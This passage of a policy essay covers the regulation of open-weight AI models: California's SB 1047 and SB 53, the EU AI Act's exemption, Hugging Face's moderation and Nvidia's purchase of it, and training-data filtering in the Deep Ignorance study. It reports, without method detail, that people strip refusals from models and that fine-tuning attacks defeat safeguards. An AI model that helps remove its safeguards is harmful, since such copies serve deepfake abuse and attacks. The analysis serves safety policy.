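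Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. DeepSeek soon gave the first objection some support, but that objection is a better argument for covering more models than for vetoing the bill.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later, after an expert group that Li helped lead recommended more transparency. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must follow a published safety framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents. SB 53 has no open source exemption, but it drops the earlier bill's duty of care over modified copies. A developer of open weights must say how it tested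 the model, but it has to test what happens when somebody removes the safeguards only if its own framework requires it.

### Whether the EU exemption rewards real openness

The exemption helps small developers most. Documentation costs much the same whether a model has ten users or ten million, and a university group in Canada has no revenue to pay for a representative in the EU. Without the exemption, some small developers would not offer their models in Europe, and European researchers would have fewer models to examine.

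Critics reply that the Act rewards companies for a fairly shallow kind of openness. The French consultancy inno3 points out that the Act's definition doesn't guarantee access to training data or any practical chance of reproducing the model. The Act has a separate exemption for AI systems, the finished products that people build with models. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, this exemption covers systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or need transparency labels. Kazeeva argues that the Act never precisely defines these open-source systems.

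The guidelines partly address the critics' concerns, since they exclude Llama, which Meta called open source for years. They are weaker on training data, because a developer that uses Apache 2.0 and publishes only a summary of its training material gets the same exemption as one that publishes all of it. The Commission could fix this by giving the full exemption only to developers that also release their evaluation results, which would add very little work for a small laboratory that had already run the tests.

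For safety, the exemption matters less than the computing threshold. Below the threshold, even the developer of a closed model has no duty under these provisions to test for dangerous abilities, only to document the tests it chose to run. Above the threshold, the Act's text doesn't create the two-tier system that Özcan and colleagues worry about, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. But an efficient open model can stay below the threshold, and a regulator with 40 people may not notice it.

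### The five questions

| Question | The AI Act's rules for models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The EU funds the regulator; developers pay to comply | The state funds enforcement; developers pay to comply |
| Who can change it? | Parliament and the member states; the Commission can revise the guidelines and the computing threshold | The state legislature; each developer can rewrite its own framework |
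| Who checks it? | The AI Office, mostly from what developers tell it | State officials, from what developers publish and report |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly removal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Has it ever stopped something a sponsor wanted? | No known case | No known case |

The EU's penalties are large enough to affect a company's decisions. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, so a fine of 3% of revenue would have been $4.9 billion, nearly 5,000 times California's maximum for one violation. Collecting a fine from a Chinese company with no European office would be harder, which is a practical reason for requiring such companies to appoint a representative.

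An order to remove an open-weight model would leave downloaded copies in use, so the Commission has to act before release or soon after. Its power to demand information may be its most useful. Muse Spark Open is over the threshold if Meta trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens. In that case, the Commission can require Meta to hand over the full evaluation results, which Meta has promised but not published, and can run its own tests on the weights.

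## Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Ai2

Most people download open weights from Hugging Face, so a European Commission order to take an open-weight model off the market would matter most there. Hugging Face has its own rules about uploads and doesn't depend on the success of any one model. Two American non-profits, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), don't depend on one either. These three organizations are good places to look for a safety norm that no dominant company controls, although Hugging Face agreed in September 2026 to sell itself to Nvidia.

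### What Hugging Face asks of uploaders

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value, which covers both what users see and how models represent real people. The current policy, dated April 2025, bans sexual content involving minors or made without consent, and content designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, people must reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove an upload, lower its ranking or suspend the account. The policy also lets the company act against unlisted content, but doesn't define how it would decide.

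Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face, which opens a public discussion on the model's page so that outsiders can follow the complaint. Someone who would rather not discuss a complaint publicly, such as a woman who finds a model made to imitate her, can email the company instead.

Uploaders can also gate a model, so that people have to log in, share contact details and accept terms before downloading it. Some uploaders approve each request themselves. Gating suits sensitive research data, such as a collection of biology papers that safety researchers use to test safeguards. But gating is optional, and an approved user can share the files with anyone.

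Model cards are also up to the uploader. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on the site, which found that uploaders had disclosed the training data for 14%, reported something about bias for 18% and specified a licence for 32%. Many of those models are probably experiments that hardly anyone downloads, so the figures may be higher for popular ones.

### What it removed and what it kept

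In June 2022 Hugging Face restricted and then blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. The company has been less consistent since. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that it took down models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice, partly because they impersonated him without consent, but left up similar models of President Biden. China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, which gave the company a reason to please Beijing, but there is no proof that it removed the models for that reason.

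Its worst failures concern sexual images of real people. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media found that users had organised to copy the models to Hugging Face, and counted about 5,000 there. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some of them after journalists sent it the links, but left others up and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders. Civitai couldn't collect money without the payment companies, so their pressure had more effect there than Hugging Face's written policy had on its own site.

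A year later AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site. Seven of them undressed a woman in a photo on request, and only 3% of the tools that the group audited had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). These tools run on Hugging Face's cloud, so the company could block such requests, as OpenAI and Google do, without having to recall downloaded weights. France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

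### Copies without safeguards

People also remove the refusals from open-weight models and upload the results, usually saying so in the name. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 of these altered models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until a tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. If Hugging Face deletes an altered model, copies remain under other accounts and on other sites.

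Hugging Face mostly leaves these models up. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a separate study, found 11,598 such models and reported that 16.5% carried a label warning that they weren't suitable for all audiences. In October 2026 Hugging Face did remove an altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found others on the site with similar descriptions, and the company didn't explain why it had treated them differently.

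There is a reasonable case for allowing some of these models. Researchers use them to study how refusals work, and security staff sometimes need a model that will examine malicious code, as Hugging Face did after the July breach. A skilled criminal can also remove the safeguards without help. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replies in Stokel-Walker's article that removing them yourself is different from being able to download the result freely. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built to work with altered models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

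Hugging Face could keep the ambiguous models and still remove the ones advertised for attacks, which its policy already appears to forbid. It can afford the reviews this would take. 10a Labs found about 12,000 altered models, copies and related files, mostly by searching for keywords. If each took half an hour to review at $50 an hour, the total would be about $300,000, and the company's revenue is about $150 million a year. Reviewing all of the more than 3 million models it hosts would cost about $75 million at the same rate, or half its annual revenue.

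Hugging Face could address 52% of the compressed copies by dealing with the three accounts that had made them. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site, although 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it. Other people could upload the same files again, but that would take work, and casual users would have more trouble finding the models in the meantime.

### Who owns the host

Hugging Face earns most of its money from cloud services, such as private versions of its site and computers for running models. Its investors include AMD, Intel and Qualcomm (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*). Google, Amazon and Nvidia also hold stakes. Because these companies compete with one another, Hugging Face had good reason not to favour any of them. In 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want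 a single dominant investor (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*).

A year later it agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue. The cloud services alone could hardly justify that price. According to an analyst whom Deutscher quotes, Nvidia will sell more chips and will also see which models and datasets are becoming popular before the press does.

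Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. According to Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, Nvidia makes a stronger promise in a securities filing, committing to let people upload and download the models they choose, in line with existing practice. A misleading statement in such a filing can have legal consequences, so this promise is more credible than one in a blog post. But these promises protect competitors and developers without requiring better moderation, and Hugging Face's existing practice includes leaving thousands of altered models online.

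The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). This question is about competition, so officials could approve the sale without considering what the site hosts. As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulatory approval. The companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

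Nvidia's ownership could make moderation looser or stricter. Nvidia profits when people run more models, including altered ones, but it has far more money for moderators than Hugging Face does and a bigger reputation to protect. Nvidia could also lower a model's ranking because the model is dangerous or because it runs better on AMD's chips, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason applied.

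### Taking dangerous text out of the training data

A host can act only after somebody has uploaded a model, but developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biological weapons. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that later tested Kimi K3.

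The researchers first searched the documents for a list of technical terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training data contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then sort the remaining documents into those to keep and those to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this step and discarded every document the search had flagged. Even with the second check, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

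The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the unfiltered data for one model and filtered versions for the others. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons.

To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the subject missing from their original training data. Safeguards that developers add at the end of training typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

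The result is impressive, but it has limits. The researchers used small models that they hadn't designed to compete with the best of their size, and Muse Spark Open has 118 times as many parameters. The attack also used little compute. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single high-end chip could do in roughly a day. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a budget of a million dollars, could train for much longer. "Unrelated abilities" also excludes legitimate biology close to the filtered topics, which a vaccine researcher might well need.

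A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful text, helped with this. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied it with documents. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for, who would also gain most from an expert-sounding model.

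### Whether large developers have adopted filtering

OpenAI had already used a form of filtering on gpt-oss. According to its model card, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical and biological material. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss, so outsiders can't tell what the filters achieved. Anthropic reported filtering experiments in August 2025, but it doesn't release weights. No large developer is known to have released a filtered open-weight model with evidence, like that in *Deep Ignorance*, that the filter's effect survives further training.

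Lost sales are a more likely obstacle to filtering than computing cost. Drug companies and universities want models that are good at biology, and a seller can relax refusals for trusted customers more easily than it can restore knowledge that was filtered out. The filter processes each document once, whatever the size of the model, so its share of the computing budget, already small for a small model, is even smaller for a large one.

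Companies that sell one version of a model and give away another have a further reason to hesitate before filtering training data. Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Meta's paid Muse Spark 1.3, so filtering the data to make the open version safer would have weakened the paid one too, unless Meta had trained a separate base model. Refusals are much more convenient because a company can add them to each version separately.

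### What Olmo and Apertus let outsiders check

Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models along with the weights, the training code and versions saved during training. Outsiders can check what the developer filtered out and whether the data included questions from a public test, in which case a high score may only reflect memorization. With the saved versions, researchers can see roughly when a model acquired an ability and what data it had been training on.

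In 2025 Ai2 added a tool called OLMoTrace, which matches passages in a model's answer to identical text in the training data, something nobody can do with Llama or Kimi K3. A match doesn't prove that the model got its answer from that document, since the same fact may appear in thousands of others, but it gives researchers a place to start looking.

Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to an Ai2 project to build open models for scientific research. Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter averaged more than $77 million every three hours. The combined $152 million is about $30 million a year over five years, far less than a single leading model can cost.

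Switzerland has funded an open model mainly with public money. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. As Mozilla notes, they published the weights, the data and the training code. They also left out material from websites that had opted out of AI training, even if they had collected it before the website opted out. The larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

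Apertus still needed Nvidia, whose chips power the Swiss supercomputer. Because the project was publicly funded, Nvidia had no say over it, but the company still made money from it. The consortium also hasn't faced the hardest safety decision, since Apertus was well behind the leading models and there was little reason to think its weights were too dangerous to publish.

### What the money has changed

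Hugging Face's moderation was already patchy when its investors were rivals, so Nvidia can't be the original cause. But the purchase has changed who will be able to fix the problem. There is no sign that Nvidia's money made Ai2 less open. Ai2 had published its training data before the grant and did so again with Olmo 3 in November 2025. Nvidia had no obvious commercial reason to object.

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers and became a formal non-profit in 2023 with support from Hugging Face, Stability AI and others. *Deep Ignorance* reports that open weights can be made safer, a finding that suits donors like these. But it also reports attacks that defeated every safeguard tested, and the researchers released their models so that others could check the work.

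The budget affected the science. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one could answer half of the biology questions, and spent the rest of their computing budget on filtering experiments. With more money, they could have tested the method on a model large enough to be dangerous. At present, only companies such as Meta and OpenAI could easily pay for that experiment, and they would face the consequences of the result.

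A funder could also lead these organisations to avoid certain subjects, which is much harder to detect. Hugging Face and EleutherAI signed the July letter in favour of open weights. Neither they nor Ai2 is known to have proposed a level of danger above which nobody should publish a model. They may simply believe that openness is safer, as they did before Nvidia paid any of them. But an organisation whose funding, research and reputation all depend on open models would find it difficult to propose such a limit.

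### The five questions

| Question | Hugging Face's content policy | Filtering, as tested in *Deep Ignorance* | Full disclosure at Ai2 and in Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Hugging Face; Nvidia if the sale goes through | EleutherAI's donors and British taxpayers | Philanthropy, American and Swiss public money, and Nvidia |
| Who can change it? | Hugging Face; later Nvidia | Each developer decides whether to filter | Each laboratory |
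| Who checks it? | Hugging Face, often after journalists or researchers complain | Anyone, using the published models and data | Anyone, using the published data and code |
| What does a breach cost? | The uploader may lose the model or the account | Nothing | Reputation |
| Has it ever stopped something a sponsor wanted? | No known case, though it has removed users' uploads | No known case | No known case on safety grounds; Apertus gave up data from sites that had opted out |

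EleutherAI and Ai2 let outsiders check far more of their work than the large companies do, but nobody else has to follow their example. Hugging Face has more power over other developers. It could refuse to host a very capable model until the developer had published the results of a worst-case fine-tuning test, and even Meta would find it inconvenient to be absent from the site. The rule would work less well on Chinese developers, who could move to ModelScope, Alibaba's similar site. Nvidia, which has put more than 500 of its own models on Hugging Face, would have to follow the rule too.
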